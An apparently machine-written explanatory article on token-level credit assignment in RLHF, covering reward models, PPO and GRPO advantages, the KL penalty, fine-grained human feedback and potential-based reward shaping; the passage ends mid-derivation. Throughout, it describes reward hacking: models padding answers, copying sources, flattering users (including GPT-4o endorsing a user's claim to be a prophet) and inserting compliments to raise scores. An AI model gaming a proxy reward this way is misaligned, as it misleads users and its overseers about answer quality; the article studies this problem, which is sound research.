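# Token-level credit assignment from whole-response preferences, and its effect on reward hacking

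## How one score for a whole response trains a model that writes token by token

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks and gives any response a numerical score. The language model then learns by trial and error to write responses that score higher. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as now one stage of a longer training process, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

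Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A response may contain hundreds of tokens, but the reward model gives the whole response one score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token contributed to that score. Some methods try to solve it by dividing the score among the tokens, and others by learning a new score for each token. The usual aim is to make training faster and steadier. Another hope is that per-token rewards might be harder for the model to exploit than a single score.

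*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The model answers, "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse," and the reward model gives this an illustrative score of 0.8. Standard training assigns the whole 0.8 to the end-of-text token and zero to every token before it. Yet the first word matters most, because if the model had begun with "No", a different sentence would have followed and presumably received a different score.

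### From preferences to a score

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI developed the recipe for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to choose the best rather than score each one, because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent scores. On a task that called for vivid description, 5,000 such choices were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

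Later work mostly uses pairs. Either way, the labeller gives a whole-response preference, a judgement that one complete response is better than another, without commenting on specific parts of either. The labeller may have had a specific reason, such as a wrong date in the third sentence, but the dataset records only the choice. The choices are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

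To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward model's score. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that the labeller picks either response. A lead of one point means a 73% chance for the leader, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

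$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs. If the reward model puts a response one point ahead and the labeller agreed, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose the other response, it is 1.31, and the correction is larger.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. The 0.8 in the Disney example is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question. This matters later because some ways of dividing a score produce parts whose sum may differ from the original by a constant shared by all responses to the prompt.

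The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. It reads the prompt and the response, and the extra layer converts the network's internal state at the final token into one number.

### Writing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a learner that finds itself in a state, takes an action, and sometimes receives a reward. For text, the state $s_t$ is the prompt together with all the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The language model is the policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$: it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Choosing a token simply appends it to the text, so the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. With $T$ for the last step and $R(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, the reward is

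$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T \\ R(x,y) & t = T. \end{cases}$$

A reward that arrives only at the end of a response is called a terminal reward. One can also treat the entire response as a single action with a single payoff. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes its set-up this way and calls it a "bandit" problem. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) counts each token as a time step, although its reward also belongs to the entire summary. The two descriptions can lead to very similar code, but only the token-by-token one allows two tokens in the same response to receive different credit.

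The language model learns through a policy gradient, a rule for changing its parameters:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \Psi_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

$J$ is the average reward that training is meant to raise. Moving the parameters along the gradient on the right makes token $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. $\Psi_t$ scales this step, and a negative value reverses it. The algorithms below and most proposals for token-level credit differ mainly in what they use for $\Psi_t$.

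A natural choice is the return from token $t$ onward, since a token cannot affect anything that came before it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. It is usually a little below 1 in games and robot tasks. In RLHF it is almost always exactly 1 because, as Lambert argues, the score applies to the whole response and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less of it.

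With a terminal reward and $\gamma = 1$, every $G_t$ in this formula equals $R(x,y)$. In the Disney example, "Yes" has a reward of zero but a return of 0.8, so training still pushes its probability up. "Indeed" and "of" also have a return of 0.8, so every token gets the same push regardless of its effect on the score.

### How much noise this adds

A hypothetical example shows how many responses it can take to detect one token's effect on the score. Suppose a response has 401 tokens and its score is the sum of their contributions. The first token adds 0.1 if it is "Yes" and subtracts 0.1 if it is "No". Each of the other 400 adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. Responses that begin with "Yes" score 0.2 higher on average, but the other tokens vary the scores with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$, ten times that gap. It takes about 800 responses of each kind for the gap to equal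 two standard errors.

For a response of 26 tokens, the scatter is 0.5, and 50 responses of each kind are enough. If the trainer could measure the first token's contribution directly, one of each would be enough.

Real scores are not sums of independent contributions, and a neural network applies what it learns from one prompt to others, so the figure of 800 does not predict how many samples real training needs. The number of samples needed probably still grows roughly in proportion to the number of other tokens that share the score. The noise does not bias the result, because over enough responses the contributions of the other tokens cancel, and "Yes" gets credit for exactly the difference it makes.

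Marvin Minsky named this difficulty the credit assignment problem in his 1961 essay "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". A chess game ends in a win or a loss after many decisions, and a program that learns from the result must divide the credit among them. Text makes this harder in one respect, because early tokens shape what can sensibly follow. After "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was", most of the sentence is already settled, so the later tokens have little effect on the score.

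### Baselines, critics and groups

Standard RLHF already does something about the noise, and any new method has to improve on that and not on the bare formula above.

The simplest remedy is a baseline. If every answer to an easy prompt scores between 5 and 6, training pushes up every token of every answer, even the worst. Subtracting a typical score of 5.5 gives better answers a positive push and worse ones a negative push. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline depends only on the state and not on the chosen token, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one and an equal push on all of them cancels out. But a baseline of one number per prompt still can't separate the contribution of "Yes" from that of "indeed", because it shifts the score of every token in an answer by the same amount.

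A finer baseline changes as the text grows. Let $V(s_t)$ be the score that the model can expect to end up with from state $s_t$, averaged over the ways in which it might continue. The advantage of a token is the amount by which choosing it beats that expectation:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Suppose the model's answers to the Disney question score 0.3 on average, and those that begin with "Yes" average 0.75. Then the advantage of "Yes" is 0.45, and the advantages of the remaining tokens in the sentence add up to 0.05. This assigns credit to individual tokens using only whole-response scores.

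$V$ is unknown, so training has to estimate it with another network, the critic or value model, which predicts the eventual score of an unfinished response. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, the advantage of a token is the return the response actually achieved from that point, minus the critic's prediction. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* starts the critic as a copy of the reward model and keeps its parameters separate from the policy's, so that early updates to the critic cannot damage the language model.

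How far to rely on the critic is a matter of one setting, $\lambda$, in a method called generalized advantage estimation. With $\gamma = 1$, define the surprise at each token as $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, now with the critic's estimates in place of the true $V$. The method adds up the surprises from token $t$ onward, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

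At $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the achieved return minus the critic's prediction, which is accurate on average but includes all the noise from later tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, only the change in the critic's estimate at that token remains, which has little noise but includes any errors the critic makes.

The usual value is 0.95. With that value, the surprise at the end of the response, when the real score arrives, reaches a token 12 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{12}$, about 54%, and a token 100 places earlier with a weight of 0.6%. In a long response, the credit given to the opening words therefore depends almost entirely on the critic's guesses.

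Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that most early RLHF work used, trains on these token-by-token advantages but limits how far they can drive each token's probability. It computes the ratio of the token's probability under the updated model to its probability when the model wrote the response. Once that ratio has moved past a limit in the direction the advantage favours, commonly above 1.2 or below 0.8, the token's advantage no longer contributes to the policy update. *REBEL* (2024) lists a discount of 1, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 and a clipping limit of 0.2 as a typical configuration for summarisation. PPO can accept token-level rewards without modification because it already uses a separate reward and advantage for each token.

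Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

for response $i$ in a group of $G$. If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the best one lies 0.3 above the average, and every token in it receives the same positive advantage. A close relative, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others and skips the division. Lambert gives two reasons for the appeal of GRPO: it saves the memory that a critic would take up, and it avoids having to train one, for which research has not established best practices. The price is that, in its usual form with one score per response, GRPO makes no distinction at all between the tokens of a response. Token-level rewards have the most room to add something here, and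 rather less where a good critic is already at work.

### The KL penalty

One part of the reward does arrive at every token. Before reinforcement learning starts, the trainer keeps a frozen copy of the language model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charges the policy for drifting away from it. Ziegler and colleagues subtract $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from the score of a response, where $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm breaks up into one term per token:

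$$r_t^{\text{total}} = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The KL penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. On average, the penalty equals this divergence. Training usually applies the reward model's score at the end of the response and the penalty at every token, as Li and colleagues also describe. GRPO usually adds the penalty directly to the training loss instead of the reward.

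The result is literally a dense reward, but it carries no information about which tokens people liked. The penalty measures how much training changed a token's probability, regardless of whether the change was an improvement. If the reference model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.9, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is $0.05 \times \ln 1.8$, or about 0.03. If training had instead raised "No" from 0.5 to 0.9, the penalty would be the same.

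Ziegler and colleagues used the per-token penalty to keep some variety in the model's output, to keep the text coherent, and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. The reward model was trained on responses from an earlier version of the language model, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. The InstructGPT paper says its per-token penalty is there to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty in 2026, according to Lambert, though many training runs on checkable reasoning problems now leave it out.

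### When the score and the goal part ways

The reward model's score is a proxy reward. Training maximises it as a stand-in for what people want, which is a good answer. Suppose labellers slightly prefer longer answers because length looks like thoroughness. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the language model learns to follow "Yes" with a paragraph on Disney's childhood in Missouri. The score goes up, but the person who asked about Mickey Mouse has to read more without learning anything else about the character. This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the intended goal.

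Something similar may have happened in the first RLHF experiments. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and people liked the results. One explanation they offer is that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Flattery is another example. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model agree so readily that it endorsed one user's claim to be a god and a prophet.

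Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of a policy under two reward functions, say the proxy and the true goal. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

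This means that some change in behaviour improves the score on one measure and lowers it on the other. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house whose attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it still leaves out the kitchen.

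Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable under this definition only if one of them is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable in this sense, whether it gives one score per response or one per token, so the definition cannot show that a token-level reward is safer than a terminal one. Any difference in safety must come from how easily and how soon training finds the harmful changes. Skalse and colleagues leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

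In many runs, the proxy reward and true quality rise together at first, but later the proxy keeps rising while quality falls. This later stage is called over-optimisation. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model does get better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means better quality. To observe this without paying for large numbers of human judgements, researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, a set-up that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits to Gao and colleagues.

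Noisy credit and a flawed proxy are separate problems, and fixing one may not help with the other. If the reward model overvalues length, a perfect division of its score would assign credit to exactly the superfluous sentences that raised it. Much may also depend on where the finer reward comes from. A method can divide the reward model's existing score, use the same whole-response preferences to train a new model that scores tokens, or ask people for more detailed labels. Only the last adds new human judgement. It is unclear whether any of these methods makes the reward harder to exploit, or whether finer credit mainly helps the model reach the same exploit sooner.

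## What a judgement of a whole response says about its tokens

A labeller who prefers one answer to another has judged two complete texts. The Bradley-Terry model treats that choice as evidence about two scores, and many different token rewards can add up to the same score. Suppose each token has its own reward and the score of a response is the sum. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the preference probability in an equivalent form:

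$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^{w} - \sum_t r_t^{l}\Big).$$

Here $r_t^{w}$ is the reward of token $t$ in the preferred response and $r_t^{l}$ is the reward of token $t$ in the rejected one. The formula depends on the token rewards only through the two sums.

### Two splits that fit equally well

Take the Disney question again, with shorter answers. "Yes, he was" scores 0.8 and "No, he wasn't" scores −0.2. The lead is one point, so the model predicts that 73% of labellers will pick the first. Here are two ways to split the scores, counting each word as one token:

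| | Yes | he | was | Total | No | he | wasn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Split B | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

Both splits predict 73% and have the same training loss. Split A rewards "Yes" and penalises "No", while split B does the reverse. More comparisons between complete answers would not distinguish the two splits, because each comparison depends only on the totals.

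There are infinitely many other splits, and a simple recipe produces them. Attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each prefix $s$ and set

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

In the sum of a response's rewards, each intermediate $\Phi$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. If $\Phi$ is zero for finished responses, every total changes by $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$, a constant that cancels in any comparison of responses to the same prompt. Split B comes from split A in this way, with $\Phi = -1.3$ after "Yes" and $-1.0$ after "Yes, he". This method covers every case of prefix-based credit, because in text each prefix is a separate state and $\Phi$ can record the running difference between two splits. Whole-text credit allows even more splits, because the reward of "Yes" may depend on the words that follow it.

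*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves a general version of this result. Even with unlimited data from labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, comparisons of complete sequences leave $\Phi$ undetermined. Comparisons of fragments would remove the ambiguity, but they would have to include unusual ones, such as a single step against an empty fragment. The ambiguity does no harm to a learner that finds the best possible policy, because all these reward functions share the same optimal policy. However, it means that comparisons of complete sequences can't establish which tokens earned the reward.

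Some ambiguity in the reward does change the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy when sequence length can vary, even though it changes no preference between sequences of equal length. For example, if labellers compared only 100-token answers, a bonus of 0.01 per token would not affect their preferences. But a model free to write 1,000 tokens could earn 9 more points than a 100-token answer would by rambling.

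The same gap affects prefix scores. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on finished responses can assign any value to an unfinished one. The paper's example is a model that gives every partial text zero and the full score at the end, which fits the preferences perfectly but doesn't help choose the next token. Real networks generalize to some extent from finished texts to unfinished ones, so their prefix scores are probably not arbitrary, but the training objective does not control them.

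Extra assumptions can make it possible to recover how a total reward splits across steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) estimates each step's reward from totals alone by least squares, the method that fits a line to scattered points. This works when the same actions in the same states recur in many runs, so that their contributions can be separated. In text, long prefixes almost never recur. A token-level method therefore has to assume that similar tokens in similar contexts contribute similar amounts, and the split it finds depends partly on that assumption.

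A learner can estimate a policy's average total reward well, and so find a good policy, without learning what each step was worth. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from total rewards needs no more data than learning from true step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their theorem bounds the error in a policy's average total reward, not in the reward assigned to each step. The result also covers Bradley-Terry preferences. It assumes that the data cover the states and actions that the new policy will visit, which is hard to satisfy for text with either kind of feedback.

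### What credit could mean

At best, preferences determine the total score of every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Scoring individual tokens also requires a definition of credit. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that researchers agree on the informal idea, an action's influence on an outcome, but not on how to measure it, and lists nine common measures. Work on language models draws mainly on four ideas of credit, which can assign very different credit to the same word.

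A token's advantage is the change it makes to the expected final score. This is prefix-based credit, so it depends on how the model would usually continue. *TIS-DPO* (2024) derives that advantages also fit the preferences as well as any other split of the score. This is because a response's advantages add up to its score minus the model's average score for the prompt, and that average cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

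Another approach is to delete or replace a token in the finished response and measure how much the score changes. The result depends on what replaces the token. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of broader qualities, such as sentiment, by having a language model rewrite responses. It found that imperfect rewrites can substantially bias the estimate because they change more than the intended quality, and it corrects for this by rewriting twice.

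A token's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in score from adding that token, taken over all the orders in which the tokens could be added. The values always add up to the full text's score minus the empty text's score. But computing them requires the reward model to score texts with words missing, which no labeller ever judged.

The last idea is to measure each token's weight in the reward model's computation, for example from its attention or gradients. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses gradients to estimate each token's influence on a reasoning step's score, then spreads that score over the step's tokens using these estimates as weights. It also keeps the step's score as a baseline for every token, to limit the effect of errors in the weights.

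### Four hard cases

Suppose someone asks whether a death cap mushroom is safe to eat, and "It is not safe" scores 1 while "It is safe" scores −1. Deleting "not" lowers the score by 2 points, twice the score of the whole answer. But if the model writes "not" 90% of the time at that point, the expected score just before it is 0.8, so the advantage of "not" is only 0.2. The deletion test measures how much the sentence depends on the word, and the advantage measures how much better the choice was than the model's usual behaviour. Attention would not settle which word matters, even if it fell mainly on "safe", because, as *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) notes, only an intervention shows what causally matters.

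Words can also matter only in combination. Suppose the right answer to a question is "New York", worth 1 point, and either word alone is worth nothing. Deleting either word loses the full point, so the deletion test assigns 2 points of credit in total. Shapley values give each word 0.5. If the model starts with "New" half the time and always follows it with "York", the advantage of "New" is 0.5 and that of "York" is zero. The deletion test can also assign too little credit when words are redundant. If an answer gives an essential warning twice, deleting either copy may not change the score, so the test may give neither copy any credit.

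In the longer Disney answer, "Yes" commits the model to everything that follows. The survey gives a similar example of a small maze where the first move alone decides whether the learner reaches the goal. Every later move has an alternative that does just as well, so only the first has a nonzero advantage. Deleting "Yes" from the finished Disney answer makes the word seem to matter very little, because the rest of the sentence still says that Disney created Mickey Mouse. Replacing only that word with "No" produces a contradiction that the model would hardly ever write. Measuring the effect of the commitment requires replacing the word and letting the model write a new continuation, and the result is then close to the word's advantage.

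In the last case, a response contains a good sentence and a bad one. A travel answer gives the correct opening hours of a museum, worth 1 point, and then invents a ticket price, worth −1.5. The total is −0.5, so a terminal reward discourages both sentences. Deleting each sentence in turn and rescoring the answer recovers the two values if the reward model scores the sentences independently. The advantage of the good sentence may still be close to zero if the language model nearly always gets the hours right. A method that only multiplies the total by positive weights cannot recover the two values, because every token gets a negative share of the total.

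*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) proposes a method for long chains of reasoning. It starts with one advantage for the whole response, lowers the weight of tokens that are highly sensitive to a counterfactual change, and rescales the weights so that they average 1. A correct step in a below-average response is therefore still discouraged. The method also moves credit away from sensitive tokens, which a replacement test would probably credit most. Methods that keep the total credit fixed can therefore still disagree about which tokens matter.

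### Credit for the score and credit for approval

Researchers usually apply these measures to the reward model's score, which may differ from what people liked. If the reward model favours length, an accurate split of its score across tokens will reward padding. This split would help an engineer find the flaw in the reward model, but a language model trained on it would learn to pad.

Splitting a response's score across its tokens adds no human judgement to the data the reward model learned from. The split may look more sensible than the original score if the network had already learned in earlier training that accuracy matters and filler does not, but it is still an informed guess about what the labellers wanted. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) presents the problem as a causal diagram in which some features of the behaviour have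 no effect on the true reward, and others affect it but are hidden from the learner. The labellers' recorded choices do not identify which features affect the true reward.

Reward models trained for similar purposes rank individual tokens differently. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model's vocabulary held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer, and the models overvalued common tokens. Even a perfect interpretation of each model would therefore give several incompatible accounts of what people value, at most one of which could be right.

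Even the narrower task of explaining the score is difficult. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study attribution methods whose parts add up to the model's output and which treat sums of models consistently, including a popular method based on Shapley values. They prove that, for reasonably flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves, for instance when an input changes slightly. They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly by running it repeatedly.

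### Asking people which part was wrong

The other way to reduce the ambiguity is to ask labellers to mark the errors in a response. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), 15 selected crowd workers marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and false or unverifiable claims in answers to factual questions. They also noted information that the answers should have included. They could check each answer against passages from Wikipedia. They labelled one answer to each of 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions.

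Two people who labelled the same 300 answers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed in 83% of cases on whether a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, in 92% on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and in 85% on whether an answer was complete. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. Wu and colleagues therefore collected labels on clauses for relevance, sentences for facts and the whole answer for completeness, so even here no human label applies to a single token.

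Each kind of error has its own reward model. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 at the end of each clause, the factual model gives a reward at the end of each sentence, and the completeness model gives one score at the end of the answer. PPO then trains the language model on a weighted sum of the three. For comparison, the workers who labelled the errors also gave whole-response preferences among four answers to each question. Each task took about six minutes per question.

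The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the ordinary preference model predicted the workers' overall choice only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The two tasks differ, but the gap suggests that a specific question gives a cleaner signal than a general one. After training, evaluators found fewer factual errors with the detailed rewards than with the preference reward. They judged the answers trained with detailed rewards more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. The difference in overall quality was smaller. On 200 test questions, the detailed rewards won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

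Removing one reward model at a time showed that the three depended on one another. Without the relevance model, answers grew 76% longer on average as the language model copied large parts of the passages, and the completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. Without the factual model, answers became more direct and contained many invented facts. Although each reward came from detailed human labels, training could still exploit it once the reward that counterbalanced it was removed.

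Another experiment by Wu and colleagues used finer rewards without any finer labels. It trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, using rewards from Perspective, an existing toxicity detector. One version gave a single reward at the end, and the other rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered or raised the detector's score. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward apart from a constant, so this is reward redistribution. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also lowered it faster. The same detector supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the result shows that the split made the proxy easier to optimise, but not whether people would have found the text less toxic.

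CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, ran a test with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers and ticked reasons, such as "It repeats itself unnecessarily." They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. Marking up a pair of answers and choosing between them took 455 seconds, 9% longer than choosing alone.

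Agreement was again weak at the finest level. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators were not asked to mark every fault, so when only one of them marked a passage, the others did not necessarily disagree. Still, a token-level reward trained directly on one annotator's marks might be quite different from one trained on another's.

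CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to create preference pairs instead of token rewards. They had Llama rewrite the disliked passages one at a time and trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Each comparison still covers two whole responses, but most of the text is the same in both, so the preference points to the passage that changed. In 263 human comparisons on 40 new prompts, the resulting model reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary preferences. That 169-point gap corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, although its confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. The number of training pairs does not explain the gain, since a version with as many pairs as the ordinary method reached 1620. Better example answers may explain part of it, because the models trained on rewrites had first learned to imitate the fully rewritten answers.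 The training also treated every rewrite as an improvement, although the annotators had only located and explained the faults and never confirmed that Llama had fixed them.

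## Splitting the score without changing its total, and what that means for reward hacking

Detailed labels take people's time, but a trainer who already has a reward model can get token rewards without them by splitting the model's score for a response among its tokens. The split is return-preserving if the token rewards in every response add up to its original score, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Researchers developed the theory for robots and simulated worlds long before anyone applied it to language models. Its central theorem implies that a return-preserving split adds no new ways to game the reward and leaves the old ways as rewarding as before.

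### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added rewards for progress towards the goal, a technique called reward shaping. According to Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the learner discovered that it could keep collecting these rewards by riding in small circles, without ever reaching the goal. Forbes and colleagues also mention a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

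A learner can gain points by circling whenever it gets a bonus for approaching the goal and no penalty for moving away. If each metre of approach earns 1 point, riding from 10 metres away to 9 and back earns 1 point each time. Subtracting 1 point for each metre of retreat would bring the round trip's total to zero, removing the incentive to circle.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. Each state $s$ again gets a number $\Phi(s)$, now called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for a step is the same difference that turned split A of the Disney answers into split B, with a discount added:

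$$F_t = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps that starts in $s_1$ and ends in $s_{T+1}$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

The potentials of the states in between cancel as before, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The learner cannot change $\Phi(s_1)$, because $s_1$ is where it starts. But it can influence where it ends, so the potential of every final state must be zero, a condition that Forbes and colleagues trace to work by Grześ in 2017. All policies then lose the same amount on average, so the best policy without the shaping reward is still the best with it.

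*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* how much the form of the bonus matters. They trained agents with PPO to cross small grids with a wall or a line of lava in the way. In one condition, a step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal earned a bonus, and a step that increased it carried no penalty. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and almost every test attempt ended in a loop. When the bonus used the same distances in potential form, 17 of 20 runs learned the task.

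*RUDDER* (2019), by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, reaches a similar guarantee without potentials. It deals with rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. Under its definition, which Li and colleagues adopt, two decision problems are return-equivalent if they differ only in how they distribute the reward and each policy has the same expected return in both. Policies therefore rank the same in both problems, so the optimal policies are the same. The reward for one step may depend on the whole sequence, which a potential does not allow.

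According to Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, *RUDDER* aims to split the reward so that the expected future return is zero. Each step is then rewarded immediately for all the return it is expected to bring. If answers that begin with "Yes" have an average final score of 0.75, the reward for "Yes" should bring the running total to 0.75, so that later tokens add nothing on average. Ng and colleagues' suggestion to use a state's value under the best policy as its potential is much the same.

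### What a flattering sentence earns

Li and colleagues' method, RED, credits each word with the change it makes to the reward model's score. In the short Disney answer, "Yes, he was", if the question alone scores 0.1 and the prefix scores after the three words are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the words get credits of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, which is the final score minus the 0.1 for the question. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the split is therefore not strictly return-equivalent to the terminal reward, but the difference depends only on the prompt.

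In Ng and colleagues' terms, the trainer has added a shaping reward to the terminal reward. The potential is the prefix score for unfinished answers and zero for finished ones.

Now suppose the model adds, "What a brilliant question!" The labellers enjoyed compliments, so the reward model raises the score to 1.1. The new sentence contains nothing about Disney, but it receives a credit of 0.3, the amount by which it raised the score. Its individual tokens may have positive or negative credits, depending on the prefix scores, but they must sum to 0.3.

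The compliment raises the answer's return by 0.3 in both cases, from 0.8 to 1.1 with a terminal reward and from 0.7 to 1.0 with the split.

### Why the best policy keeps its hacks

The example generalises, and the argument needs only a few premises. Let a hack be a response that the proxy overrates, so that its score is higher than its true quality deserves. The flattering answer is one. Write $\tilde r_t$ for the token rewards after the split. Because the split is return-preserving, they add up to $R(x,y) - c(x)$ for every response, where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Finally, training ranks policies by their expected total reward. The expected total after the split is

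$$\tilde J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\big] = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\big].$$

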